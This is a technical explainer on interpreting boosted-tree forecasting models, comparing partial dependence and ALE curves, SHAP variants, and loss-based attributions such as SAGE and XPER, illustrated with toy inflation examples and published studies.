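Gain and permutation importance reduce each predictor to a single number. A partial dependence plot is a curve of the model's average prediction as one predictor takes each of its values in turn. A forecaster can see from it whether the predictor raises or lowers the forecasts, by how much, and over which values. The calculation does not use the outcomes, so the curve cannot show whether the forecasts are accurate.

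### Two ways to compute the curve

The direct, brute-force method sets the predictor to a value v in every row of the data, leaves the other columns alone and averages the model's predictions:

PD(v) = (1/n) · [F(v, x₁) + F(v, x₂) + … + F(v, xₙ)]

Here F is the model and xᵢ stands for the other predictors' values in observation i. In the two-tree model, setting A to 0 in all six rows gives four predictions of 1.5 and two of 3, which average 2. Setting A to 1 gives an average of 8. The same calculation for B gives averages of 4.5 at 0 and 6 at 1. Changing A from 0 to 1 therefore raises the average prediction by 6, and the same change in B raises it by 1.5.

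Brute force needs n predictions, one per training observation, for every point on the curve. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, suggest computing only a few points, such as the predictor's deciles. For trees, Friedman proposed a faster method that goes through each tree once for each value v of the predictor. At a split on that predictor, the method follows the branch that v falls into. At any other split it follows both branches, weighting each by the share of training observations that went that way. The weighted leaf values, summed over all the trees, give the curve's height at v.

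For A = 0, the first tree contributes −3. The second tree splits on B, so it contributes (4/6)·(−0.5) + (2/6)·1 = 0. Adding the starting value of 5 gives 2, the same as before.

The two methods can disagree when trees have more than one split. Take a single tree that forecasts inflation from the oil price and a petrol price that is either low or high. It splits on petrol first. With low petrol, it forecasts 1% if oil is below 55 and 2% otherwise. With high petrol, it forecasts 3% if oil is below 75 and 5% otherwise. The training data have six months:

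| Month | Oil price | Petrol price | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | Low | 1 |
| 2 | 50 | Low | 1 |
| 3 | 60 | Low | 2 |
| 4 | 70 | High | 3 |
| 5 | 80 | High | 5 |
| 6 | 90 | High | 5 |

Switching petrol from low to high raises the average forecast by 2 (from 1.67 to 3.67) with the brute-force method and by 3 (from 1.33 to 4.33) with the weighted pass. Oil is above 75 in a third of all months but in two-thirds of the months with high petrol. The weighted pass uses the two-thirds figure, so its estimate of petrol's effect includes part of oil's.

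If the predictor is independent of the others in the training data, these shares are the same, so the two methods agree as long as the brute-force average also uses the training data. They also agree if every tree has a single split, even when the predictors are correlated.

Monthly economic series rarely meet either condition, so the choice of method matters. Scikit-learn uses the weighted pass by default for tree models that support it, according to its *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*. *Partial Dependence Trees* reports the same default for boosted trees in the R package *pdp*. In scikit-learn's older gradient boosting models, the weighted pass also omits the starting prediction, according to *sklearn.inspection.partial_dependence*. A's curve would then have the same shape but run from −3 to 3 instead of from 2 to 8.

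*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) shows that SHAP values computed with the same shortcut can differ between two trees that make identical predictions. More data does not necessarily remove the error. The paper's alternative, FastPD, first records which observations would reach each leaf if the tree ignored its splits on the predictor of interest, then reuses these records for every point on the curve. It gives the same result as the brute-force calculation with much less computation.

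### Direction, shape and range

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, fitted 6,000 boosted trees to census data on 30,162 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The predicted chance rose with age until about 50 and then fell, a change of direction that a high importance score for age would not show. The chance also rose with weekly working hours, most steeply between 30 and 50.

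The end of a partial dependence curve is often the most useful part for a forecaster. A tree's prediction changes only when a predictor crosses a threshold, and all thresholds lie within the range of the training data, so the curve is flat beyond that range.

In the inflation model, where all splits on wage growth are below 4%, the partial dependence curve might rise from 2% inflation at low wage growth to 3.5% inflation at wage growth just below 4%, then stay flat. A forecaster who marks the current wage growth of 6% on the plot can see that it lies on the flat part, where a further rise in wage growth would not change the model's forecast.

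A partial dependence curve can flatten because the outcome stops changing with the predictor or because the model had little training data in that range. In house-sale data from Ames, Iowa, Greenwell and colleagues found that predicted prices rose with living area and then levelled off. This may be a real pattern if the data included many large houses, but if there were hardly any, the curve is flat because trees cannot extrapolate a trend. The analyst should therefore mark the training values along the axis, together with the predictor's current value.

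By default, scikit-learn computes the partial dependence curve only between the predictor's 5th and 95th percentiles. With 240 months of data, this leaves out roughly the 12 lowest and 12 highest values, so the plot may not cover the predictor's current value.

### A clear curve for a useless predictor

B's curve has a step of 1.5, a quarter as high as A's, although B is unrelated to new outcomes. The model learned this step from two training observations and applies it to every forecast. New outcomes would not change the curve, because partial dependence averages only the model's predictions. If the two groups separated by A later averaged 4 and 6 instead of 2 and 8, A's curve would still run from 2 to 8.

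The curve correctly describes the model, and B's step is part of the reason this month's forecast is high. To learn whether the forecast should include that step, a forecaster needs to check it against the outcomes.

### When the average hides an interaction

A partial dependence curve can be flat even when the model relies on the predictor. Suppose the outcome is x₁·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each equals +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a model has learned this rule exactly. Whether x₁ is set to +1 or −1, half the predictions are +1 and half are −1, so they average zero and the curve for x₁ is flat. The same is true of x₂. But shuffling x₁ gives half the predictions the wrong sign. Each of these is off by 2, a squared error of 4, so the mean squared error rises from 0 to 2. The permutation importance of each predictor is therefore 2, twice the variance of the outcome.

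An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot avoids the cancellation by drawing a separate line for each observation; the partial dependence curve is the average of these lines. In the x₁·x₂ example, the lines for x₁ rise from −1 to +1 where x₂ is +1 and fall from +1 to −1 where x₂ is −1. In the two-tree model, A and B do not interact, so the lines for A are parallel, running from 1.5 to 7.5 or from 3 to 9 depending on B.

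With hundreds of observations, the lines become hard to tell apart. Scikit-learn can start them all at zero, so that they differ only in shape. Colouring them by a second predictor can show where an interaction comes from. A forecaster may need only the line for the current month, which shows how the forecast would change if the oil price were different and everything else stayed as it is now.

A partial dependence plot for two predictors can also show an interaction between them. In scikit-learn's example, boosted trees predict the number of bicycle rentals. Above 20°C, the prediction depends mainly on humidity, while at lower temperatures it depends on both temperature and humidity.

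### Accumulated local effects

Like shuffling, ICE lines and partial dependence curves use impossible cases, such as a high oil price combined with petrol prices from months when oil was cheap. Apley tested the effect with 200 observations of two nearly equal predictors. The outcome was x₁ + x₂², without noise, and the model was a single tree with 100 leaves. The tree's partial dependence curve was far too high at low values of x₁, because the average included cases with low x₁ and high x₂, where the tree had no data.

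Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), measures only small changes near real observations. For the oil price, the procedure is:

1. Divide the range of oil prices into intervals with about the same number of months in each.
2. For each month, make two forecasts, one with oil at the lower end of its interval and one with oil at the upper end. Leave the month's other predictors unchanged and take the difference.
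3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages, starting from the lowest interval.
5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the data.

For the tree with oil and petrol, three intervals give the following results. A price on a boundary belongs to the interval below it.

| Oil price interval | Months | Differences | Average | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
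| 40 to 50 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 to 70 | 3, 4 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 70 to 90 | 5, 6 | 2, 2 | 2 | 2.5 |

Subtracting the average running total of 1 gives a curve of −1, −0.5 and 1.5 at the upper ends of the three intervals. ALE rises by 2.5 from the lowest oil price to the highest. Partial dependence rises by only 1.5, from 2 to 3.5, because half of the cases it averages at an oil price of 90 have low petrol, a combination that never occurred. The forecasts rise by 4 from month 1 to month 6, but part of that rise comes from petrol. ALE removes petrol's own contribution by changing only the oil price within each month and comparing the resulting forecasts.

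In Apley's test, the ALE curves were close to the true effects, and over 50 repetitions with neural networks they were much more accurate than partial dependence. In the census data, however, the two curves were nearly identical for the boosted trees. If the model is additive, the two curves have the same shape even when the predictors are correlated. Correlation matters most when the model also contains interactions, including accidental ones that trees create where there is no data.

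ALE also takes little computation because it needs only two predictions per observation, regardless of the number of intervals. Apley's ALE curves for single predictors took about 9 seconds each, compared with 9 minutes for brute-force partial dependence. Friedman's weighted pass would narrow that gap for trees.

The result depends on the number of intervals. For the oil price, one interval gives a total rise of 1.5, the same as partial dependence. Two intervals give 3, three give 2.5 and six give 3. Wide intervals bring back impossible combinations, and narrow ones contain few observations. Apley used 500 intervals for the census data, or about 60 people in each, while *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which introduces a rule-based prediction method, uses 20. With 240 months of data, 20 intervals contain 12 months each, so a forecaster should check whether the curve changes with 10 or 40 intervals.

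An ALE curve can also depend on the correlation between predictors as well as on the model. For the model x₁·x₂ with normally distributed predictors, each with a variance of 1, and a correlation of ρ between them, Apley derives the curve for x₁ as

ALE(x₁) = ρ·(x₁² − 1)

For the same model, the ALE curve is U-shaped if ρ is positive, flat if ρ is zero and an upside-down U if ρ is negative. Partial dependence is flat in all three cases. Apley considers the debate over which curve is better largely academic, because with such a strong interaction neither predictor's curve should be read alone. For a forecaster, though, an ALE curve can become outdated when the correlation between the predictors changes, even if nobody has retrained the model.

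### Importance scores from the spread of a curve

Greenwell and colleagues turn partial dependence into an importance score by measuring how far the curve is from flat. For a continuous predictor, the score is the standard deviation of the points on the curve. For a categorical one, it is the highest point minus the lowest, divided by four. If A and B count as categorical, A scores 6/4 = 1.5 and B scores 1.5/4 = 0.375. B has 20% of the total score, compared with 5% of the gain, mainly because gain uses squared differences.

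For a boosted model of the Ames house prices, the new score and gain had the same top three predictors, with second and third place swapped. This agreement shows that the score is reasonable there, but not that it adds much information beyond gain. The standard deviation gives every distinct value of the predictor the same weight, so a few extreme months can affect the score more than their number justifies. Greenwell and colleagues suggest more robust measures of spread.

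The score is zero for both predictors in the x₁·x₂ example. To detect interactions, Greenwell and colleagues compute the spread of one predictor's partial dependence curve at each value of another predictor and check how much that spread varies. With boosted trees on simulated data, this method identified the only real interaction among ten predictors. But it would also give zero for x₁·x₂, because the rising and falling lines have the same spread.

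Zhu and Apley base their scores on ALE. Their main-effect score, the variance of the ALE curve, can still miss interactions. For the total effect, they link individual differences across the intervals into many separate curves, instead of averaging the differences within each interval, and take the variance over all the curves. One version links differences of similar size, which inflates the scores for boosted trees because their predictions are jagged. The version they prefer for such models links observations with similar values of the other predictors.

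They tested the scores on 10,000 simulated observations with four predictors. Predictors 2 and 3 had a correlation of 0.9. Predictors 1, 2 and 3 had equally strong main effects, predictors 1 and 2 also interacted, and predictor 4 was irrelevant. The table gives the results for boosted trees, with the ALE and permutation scores square-rooted to put them in the units of the prediction.

| Predictor | True total effect | ALE total effect | Permutation | Share of gain |
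|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.63 | 1.65 | 2.29 | 25% |
| 2 | 1.63 | 1.56 | 2.04 | 13% |
| 3 | 1.15 | 1.17 | 1.77 | 62% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.3% |

Predictor 3 received most of the gain importance, although predictors 1 and 2 matter more. Early splits on predictor 3 probably captured much of predictor 2's effect. The ALE scores were close to the true values. Permutation scores should be √2 times the total effects, so their correct values are 2.31, 2.31, 1.63 and 0. Compared with these, the permutation score was too low for predictor 2 and too high for predictor 3. Zhu and Apley criticise permutation for tending to rank predictor 3 above predictor 2, but this happened only in their random forest, and the permutation ranking for the boosted trees was correct.

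ALE scores also avoid a problem that Zhu and Apley see in conditional permutation, which gives correlated predictors low scores. In a linear model whose predictors have a variance of 1, a predictor's ALE score is its squared coefficient, whatever its correlations. Suppose one predictor has a coefficient of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with another, and an unrelated predictor has a coefficient of 0.5. Their ALE scores are 1 and 0.25, but their conditional permutation scores are 0.38 and 0.5, which ranks the predictor with the smaller coefficient higher. However, ALE scores do not show which data series a forecaster could drop, because two overlapping series can both score high.

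Comparing a predictor's main-effect and total-effect ALE scores can also reveal interactions. In a neural network that predicted hourly bicycle rentals, the working-day indicator had a main effect of only 0.09 but a total effect of 0.56, the second highest of ten predictors. Working days have rush-hour peaks that other days lack, and these differences in rentals largely cancel out when averaged over the day.

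Borgonovo and colleagues propose two other scores based on the ALE intervals. One averages the squared differences across the intervals. The other first divides each difference by the width of its interval, to counter numerical problems with fine grids. Neither suits a tree's sudden steps very well. For a single step and equally wide intervals over evenly spread data, doubling the number of intervals halves the first score, because the interval with the step contains half as many observations. The second score doubles, because dividing by half the width quadruples the squared value for that interval, while the number of observations in it only halves.

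### Reading the curve next to an accuracy score

None of these curve-based scores uses the outcomes, so they all share the limitation seen with B. A forecaster can take the outcomes into account by comparing the curve with permutation importance on new data.

In an additive model, the partial dependence curve, shifted to average zero, is the predictor's contribution f from the previous section. With squared error, the comparison is

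ratio = permutation importance / (2 × variance of the curve)

where the variance is taken over the predictor's values in the new data. The ratio is the factor by which the analyst would have to multiply the contribution to get the lowest squared error on those data.

| Predictor | Permutation importance | Variance of the curve | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, link unchanged | 18 | 9 | 1 |
| A, link weakened | 6 | 9 | 1/3 |
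| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

A ratio of 1 means that the step in the curve has the right size. When A's groups average 4 and 6, the true difference is 2 and the model's step is 6, so the ratio is 1/3. A ratio below 1/2 means that the contribution makes the forecasts worse, as the previous section showed. For deeper trees the ratio is only a rough guide, because interactions add to permutation importance without adding to the variance of the curve. If the curve is flat but the permutation score is clearly positive, the ICE lines are worth checking.

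The forecaster should also check which part of the curve the test months cover. If wage growth stayed between 2% and 3.5% throughout the test, a good accuracy score is evidence for the rising part of the curve but not for forecasts at 6%, where the curve is flat.

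## What do SHAP values add, and when do they measure accuracy?

A SHAP value is one predictor's share of a single forecast. If a model forecasts 5% inflation this month and its average forecast is 3%, the SHAP values divide the two-point difference among wage growth, the oil price and the other predictors. Analysts also average the sizes of these values across forecasts to rank predictors. Such a ranking measures how far each predictor moves the forecasts, whether or not the forecasts are right. SHAP values measure accuracy only when the analyst divides the loss, rather than the forecast, among the predictors.

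### Dividing one forecast

Lloyd Shapley proposed the underlying rule in 1953 to divide the earnings of a group among its members. Suppose the members join one at a time, and each gets the amount by which earnings rise on joining. That amount depends on who is already there, so the rule averages it over all possible orders. In a forecasting model, the members are the predictors, and v(S) is the average forecast when only the predictors in the set S are known. With p predictors, the value of predictor j is

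φⱼ = sum over all sets S without j of [|S|!·(p − |S| − 1)!/p!] · [v(S with j) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of predictors in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the predictors in S come before j.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) illustrates this with a model of disease risk. The risk is 80 for people with both a fever and a cough and 0 for everyone else. All four combinations are equally common, so the average is 20. For someone with both symptoms, knowing about the fever raises the expected risk from 20 to 40, and knowing about the cough as well raises it to 80. In this order fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. The other order reverses these amounts, and averaging the two orders gives each symptom a SHAP value of 30. When Lundberg, Erion and Lee asked 34 people to divide the 60 points between the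 symptoms, an equal split was the most common answer.

In the two-tree model, the order makes no difference because A and B do not interact. The forecast for observation 6 is 9, which is 4 above the average. A has a SHAP value of 3 and B has 1, the same as their contributions f in the earlier sections.

In models with interactions, the same value of a predictor can have different SHAP values in different cases. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) found that in a boosted model of mortality trained on 14,407 people, a blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more in younger people than in older ones. Plotting every person's SHAP values also showed that some predictors hardly mattered on average but had large effects on the predicted risk for a few people. In the inflation model, freight costs could similarly have almost no effect in most months but a large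 one in a crisis.

### How TreeSHAP computes the values

With 20 predictors, the Shapley formula uses more than a million combinations of known and unknown predictors. TreeSHAP, an algorithm by Lundberg and colleagues, avoids going through them all for tree models. The forecast is the sum of the trees' outputs, and its Shapley values are the sums of the trees' Shapley values, so the algorithm can treat each tree separately. Its two versions handle unknown predictors differently.

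The path-dependent version uses Friedman's weighted pass from the previous section, which follows both branches at a split on an unknown predictor. The algorithm goes through each tree once and tracks the proportion of sets of known predictors of each size that reach each leaf, which avoids a separate pass for every set. Computing time is proportional to T·L·D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the maximum depth. Lundberg, Erion and Lee report a time of 0.08 seconds for a model with 100 predictors and 1,000 trees of depth 10.

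The interventional version fills in unknown predictors from background data, such as a sample of past months. It compares the current month with one background month at a time. When the two months take different branches at a split, the algorithm follows both. Reaching a particular leaf then requires a predictors to have the current month's values and b predictors to have the background month's values. As *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains, this condition makes the calculation short. For a leaf with value w, each of the a predictors gains

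w·(a − 1)!·b!/(a + b)!

and each of the b predictors loses

w·a!·(b − 1)!/(a + b)!

The algorithm adds these amounts up over all leaves and trees, then averages over the background months.

A third definition, the conditional one, averages the forecasts over cases that are realistic given the known predictors. The oil and petrol tree from the previous section shows how much the choice of definition matters. In month 6, oil is at 90, petrol is high and the forecast is 5, which is 2.17 above the average.

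| Version | Average forecast, only oil known | Average forecast, only petrol known | SHAP value of oil | SHAP value of petrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | 3.50 | 4.33 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| Interventional | 3.50 | 3.67 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| Conditional | 5.00 | 4.33 | 1.42 | 0.75 |

Each pair of SHAP values adds up to 2.17, but petrol ranks higher in the first two rows and oil in the third. In the conditional version, an oil price of 90 already implies a high petrol price, because high oil and petrol prices occurred together in the data.

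Lundberg and colleagues meant the path-dependent version to approximate the conditional one, and *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) classifies it as conditional. But the approximation is poor when predictors are correlated. According to *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022), the path-dependent version implicitly assumes that the predictors used in splits are independent of the rest.

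Path-dependent SHAP values also depend on how the tree is arranged. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) constructs two trees that make identical predictions but split on their two predictors in different orders. The path-dependent values ranked the predictors differently for at least 27% of the data, although training was about equally likely to produce either tree. In a similar example by Liu and colleagues, a predictor's SHAP value changed sign. Interventional SHAP values avoid this problem because they depend only on the predictions. They were not the software's default in 2019 but were by 2023, so older and newer analyses may not be comparable.

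### Why mean absolute SHAP values can be better than gain

The usual global score for a predictor is its mean absolute SHAP value, averaged over all observations. Lundberg, Erion and Lee prefer this score to gain because of a property they call consistency, which means that a predictor's importance should not fall if the model changes so that the predictor has a larger effect on the output.

They compare the fever-and-cough model with a second one in which a cough adds 10 to the risk. In the second model, the risk is 10 with a cough alone and 90 with both symptoms, so a cough matters more than in the first. The first model's tree splits on fever before cough, while the second model's tree splits on cough first. The scores below assume that both models predict perfectly and that the four combinations of symptoms are equally common.

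| Score | Cough, first model | Cough, second model | Fever, first model | Fever, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain per observation | 800 | 625 | 400 | 800 |
| Permutation importance | 1,600 | 2,050 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 20 | 25 | 20 | 20 |

Cough's gain falls although its effect has grown, because cough has moved to the top of the tree. As with the two switches, the later split gets more of the credit.

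The example is a good argument against using gain to compare predictors, but it supports permutation importance as much as SHAP. The formal guarantee covers only the signed SHAP values for a single prediction. It doesn't extend to the average of their absolute values, because a SHAP value that rises from −3 to −1 falls in absolute value. Sun calls this average merely heuristic and notes that, like gain, it favours predictors with many distinct values.

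### Large SHAP values do not imply accuracy

In the two-tree model, A's SHAP value is always −3 or +3, so its mean absolute value is 3. B's SHAP value is −0.5 in four observations and +1 in two, so its mean absolute value is 2/3. B therefore gets 18% of the total mean absolute SHAP value, compared with 5% of the gain.

Computing the score on new data does not solve this, because the calculation, like partial dependence, never uses the outcomes. If B equals 1 in a third of new cases, its score is still 2/3, although it makes the forecasts worse. If A's link to the outcome disappeared, the model would still predict 2 and 8, and A would still score 3. A chart of mean absolute SHAP values from a test period therefore does not test the model's out-of-sample accuracy.

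### Dividing the loss

Covert, Lundberg and Lee applied the Shapley rule to the loss in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. Their method, SAGE, redefines v(S) as

v(S) = loss of the average prediction − loss when only the predictors in S are known

When a predictor is unknown, the method averages the model's predictions over that predictor's possible values and then computes the loss. The scores add up to the total reduction in loss compared with predicting the same average for every case. A negative score means the predictor made the predictions worse.

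For an additive model with independent predictors and squared error, the SAGE score of predictor j equals the benefit of its contribution fⱼ, which the section on permutation importance gave as

2·Cov(r, fⱼ) − Var(fⱼ)

where r is again the outcome minus the rest of the prediction. This amount does not depend on which other predictors are already known, so averaging over orders changes nothing.

On new data, A scores 9 and B scores −0.5. Their sum, 8.5, is the amount by which the model's mean squared error is lower than that of a constant forecast of 5. If A's link disappeared, its score would be 0 − 9 = −9.

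*Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* (Hué, Hurlin and colleagues, 2023) also splits a model's performance among its predictors using the Shapley rule, but reverses two steps. Its method, XPER, computes the loss at each possible value of an unknown predictor and then averages the losses. The starting point is the model's own forecasts matched with random outcomes, rather than a constant forecast. For an additive model with independent predictors, the Var(fⱼ) term drops out and the score is 2·Cov(r, fⱼ), the same as permutation importance. B then scores 0 because its useless adjustments are already part of the starting point.

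The table compares the measures on the two-tree model. Gain comes from the training data and the other scores from new data. The last column assumes that outcomes in the new data average 5 in both of A's groups.

| Measure | A | B | A, if its link disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 54 | 3 | 54 |
| Step in the partial dependence curve | 6 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 3 | 0.67 | 3 |
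| Permutation importance | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| XPER, in squared error | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Refit importance | 9 | −0.5 | −9 |
| SAGE | 9 | −0.5 | −9 |

Only refit importance and SAGE show the damage. They agree here because A and B do not overlap, but SAGE needs no retraining.

The difference between SAGE and XPER is easy to miss. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, writes the SAGE formula with the averaging outside the loss, which is the XPER version. Sampling can blur the two as well. If the software averages the predictions over m randomly drawn background cases before computing the loss, the expected score in an additive model is

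2·Cov(r, fⱼ) − (1 − 1/m)·Var(fⱼ)

With m = 1 this is the XPER score, and B gets 0. With m = 100, B gets −0.495, close to the correct −0.5.

### Evidence from real data

Hué and colleagues trained XGBoost to predict defaults on car loans, using ten predictors and 7,440 borrowers. The model had an AUC of 0.75 on the 30% of borrowers held out for testing, compared with 0.5 for guessing. XPER, which divides this improvement among the predictors, attributed about 40% of it to the amount borrowed, which accounted for only 28% of the total mean absolute SHAP values. The price of the car was more than twice as important by SHAP as by XPER. A record of recent credit problems had the highest average gain per split but ranked ninth of ten in its contribution to the test AUC.

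These gaps show that how much a feature changes predictions can differ a lot in practice from how much it improves them. They do not show which ranking is right, since nobody knows the true importances. The training and test sets also seem to come from the same period, so the study does not test whether the contributions hold in later periods.

Covert and colleagues tested their SAGE scores by training new models on several thousand random subsets of the predictors and measuring the correlation between the sum of a subset's scores and its model's performance. For bicycle rentals, starting from an XGBoost model, the correlation was 0.982 for SAGE, 0.980 for permutation importance and 0.965 for refit importance, which removes one predictor at a time. For German credit data, it was 0.957 for both SAGE and permutation importance, but 0.262 for refit importance. On these two data sets, SAGE did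 clearly better than refit importance and about as well as permutation importance.

Loss attribution can also show when a predictor stops working. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model on one year of hospital records to predict how long procedures would take, then followed it for three more years. As a test, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through. The overall error did not reveal the swap, but the loss attributed to one of the room indicators did. An indicator for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, reduced the error at first but increased it later, after changes in technology and staffing altered the length of the related procedures.

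Their calculation compares each case with one background case at a time, as with m = 1 above, so a link that had only weakened would score about zero. A clearly harmful score suggests that the link had reversed. Averaging the predictions first would help forecasters catch weakening links earlier.

### Computing time and background data

SAGE is exact only when the software can evaluate every set of predictors. Otherwise it draws a test case and a random order, reveals the predictors one at a time and records how the loss changes. The variance of the scores is inversely proportional to the number of draws. Covert and colleagues needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer model evaluations with this sampling than when they explained the loss of every case separately. They suggest stopping when the largest standard error is, for example, 1% of the range of the scores. As with repeated shuffles, the standard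 error covers only the random sampling. *iSAGE* (2023) adapts the method to data that arrive continuously.

Interventional SHAP values take longer to compute with a larger background sample, but the variance of their sampling error falls in inverse proportion to the sample's size. Lundberg and colleagues used 200 cases, and Filom and colleagues cite a recommended range of 100 to 1,000. Filom and colleagues also derive a faster method for CatBoost, whose trees use the same split across each level, and this method uses the whole training set.

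The background also determines what the forecast is compared with. With all six observations as background, A's SHAP value is 3 for observation 6 and −3 for observation 1. With only the first three, where A is always 0, the average forecast is 2 and A's values become 6 and 0. Likewise, an inflation forecast will have different SHAP values when compared with the low-inflation years than when compared with the past twelve months. An analyst who compares SHAP values over time should therefore keep the background fixed, or the values may change even when the forecast does not.

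### The dispute over correlated predictors

The choice between interventional and conditional SHAP values matters most for features that are near-copies, such as A and D. For example, the model might split only on A, while D still equals A in the new data.

| Version | SHAP values when A = D = 1 | SAGE scores |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | A 3, D 0 | A 9, D 0 |
| Conditional | A 1.5, D 1.5 | A 4.5, D 4.5 |

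Supporters of the interventional version object to giving D any credit, because the model doesn't use it. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) makes this criticism of SAGE and adds that most predictors get nonzero scores, so the list of important ones becomes too long to use. *The Anatomy of Machine Learning-Based Portfolio Performance* (Goulet Coulombe, Rapach and colleagues, 2025), which divides the performance of stock forecasts among predictors, also uses the interventional version, following an argument by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum that it allocates contributions more fairly.

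Covert and colleagues prefer the conditional definition for three reasons. First, among all predictions that use only the known predictors, the conditional average is closest to the full model's prediction in squared error. A cruder substitute could exaggerate how much accuracy the model loses. Second, if the model is the best possible, the conditional scores measure how much information each predictor carries about the outcome, and they cannot be negative. Third, the conditional definition avoids impossible cases such as A = 1 with D = 0. However, their software draws the unknown predictors independently of the known ones, because realistic conditional values are hard to generate. They call this an approximation and would like to see it replaced.

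The two sides are partly answering different questions, as with ordinary and conditional permutation. A forecaster who wants to know why this month's forecast is high needs the interventional version. The conditional version is better for assessing how much information a data series contains about inflation, even if the model doesn't use that series.

Neither version shows which series the forecaster could stop buying. D's conditional score of 4.5 makes D look useful, and A's interventional score of 9 makes A look indispensable, but both had refit scores of 0, so the forecaster could drop either column alone. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which Shapley scores are unsuitable for selecting predictors. The analyst can avoid part of the dispute by treating A and D as a single member of the group. The pair then has a SAGE score of 9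 in both versions.

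## How far do in-sample importance and forecasting contribution differ in practice?

Few forecasting studies compute an in-sample importance score and a loss attribution for the same model. The available evidence suggests the two can rank predictors quite differently, mainly when a relationship changes after training. Otherwise, they often agree on the top few predictors.

### Comparing the two rankings

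Borup, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues (2022) directly compared in-sample importance with forecasting contribution in *The Anatomy of Out-of-Sample Forecasting Accuracy*. They forecast US inflation using several machine-learning models and many predictors, and scored each predictor in three ways.

| Score | What it divides among the predictors | Uses outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| In-sample Shapley importance | Predictions for the training data | No |
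| Out-of-sample Shapley importance | Forecasts for later data | No |
| Performance-based Shapley value (PBSV) | Loss of those forecasts | Yes |

The three scores distinguish two gaps that are easy to confuse. A difference between the first and second scores means the models rely more or less heavily on a predictor in later data than in the training data. A difference between the second and third means this reliance did not make the forecasts more accurate.

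The PBSV is a loss attribution, like SAGE, but for walk-forward forecasts. As in SAGE, the software reveals the predictors one at a time in many random orders and credits each with the change in loss. At every stage, though, it makes forecasts for all dates, using the model trained at each date, and computes the loss of the whole series. The result is an exact division of the loss:

loss = loss of the average forecasts + PBSV₁ + PBSV₂ + … + PBSVₚ

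The sign is the reverse of SAGE's, so a negative value means the predictor improved the forecasts. If the noise in new outcomes has a variance of 0.8, the two-tree model has an expected squared error of 1.3, which is the sum of 9.8 for the constant forecast, −9 for A and +0.5 for B.

Because the software computes the loss on a whole series, it can also divide measures such as root mean squared error, which is not an average of monthly losses, among the predictors. A then gets −2.15 and B gets +0.16. With this measure, a predictor's contribution depends on the order in which predictors are added, even in an additive model. B adds 0.08 to the error of a constant forecast but 0.25 to the error of a model that already has A, because the same noise increases root mean squared error more when the other errors are small.

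Borup and colleagues also propose a model accordance score, which compares the ranking by in-sample importance with the ranking by PBSV. The forecasting library macroforecast includes a function for it. However, comparing ranks doesn't show whether a variable improves or worsens the forecasts. In the two-tree model, A ranks first and B second on both scores, so the rankings agree even though B makes the forecasts worse. The forecaster also needs to check the signs of the PBSVs.

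For US inflation, Borup and colleagues found "important discrepancies" between in-sample importance and the PBSVs. They used simulations to study three possible sources: overfitting, structural breaks (lasting changes in a relationship) and changes in how much the predictors vary.

### How overfitting, breaks and volatility separate the rankings

A model with one linear predictor is enough to see how each of these works. Let the predictor have an average of zero and a variance of V, let b be the slope that the model learned, and let β be the true slope in new data. In the training data, the predictor lowers the mean squared error by b²·V. In new data, the formula from the section on permutation importance, 2·Cov(r, f) − Var(f), becomes

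benefit = b·(2β − b)·V

If the model learned the right slope and nothing changes, β equals b and the benefit is also b²·V, so the in-sample score is a good guide to the forecasts.

In the overfitting case, the true slope is zero and the fitted slope b is due to chance in the training data. The benefit is −b²·V, so the predictor increases error in new data by exactly as much as it appeared to reduce it in training. For predictor B, both amounts are 0.5 per observation. More training data shrinks b, and therefore both the apparent reduction and the actual increase.

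With a break, the slope was real in the training data but changes later. If it drops to zero, the resulting forecast error is calculated the same way but is usually larger, because a real relationship usually has a much larger b. In-sample importance stays high, as A's gain did when its link disappeared, because the old observations still contain the relationship.

Retraining corrects this only slowly. Suppose the slope on freight costs was 1 for 240 months, with V = 1, and then dropped to 0. The table compares a model trained on all past months with one trained on the latest 120.

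| Months since the link vanished | All months: in-sample reduction | All months: benefit in new data | Latest 120: in-sample reduction | Latest 120: benefit in new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 60 | 0.64 | −0.64 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 120 | 0.44 | −0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| 240 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Twenty years after the break, the linear model trained on all months still gives freight costs a quarter of their original in-sample importance. Boosted trees can do better if another predictor, such as the level of interest rates, happens to separate the old months from the new ones. The trees can then split on that predictor first and use freight costs only in the old conditions, but they need data from after the break to learn this.

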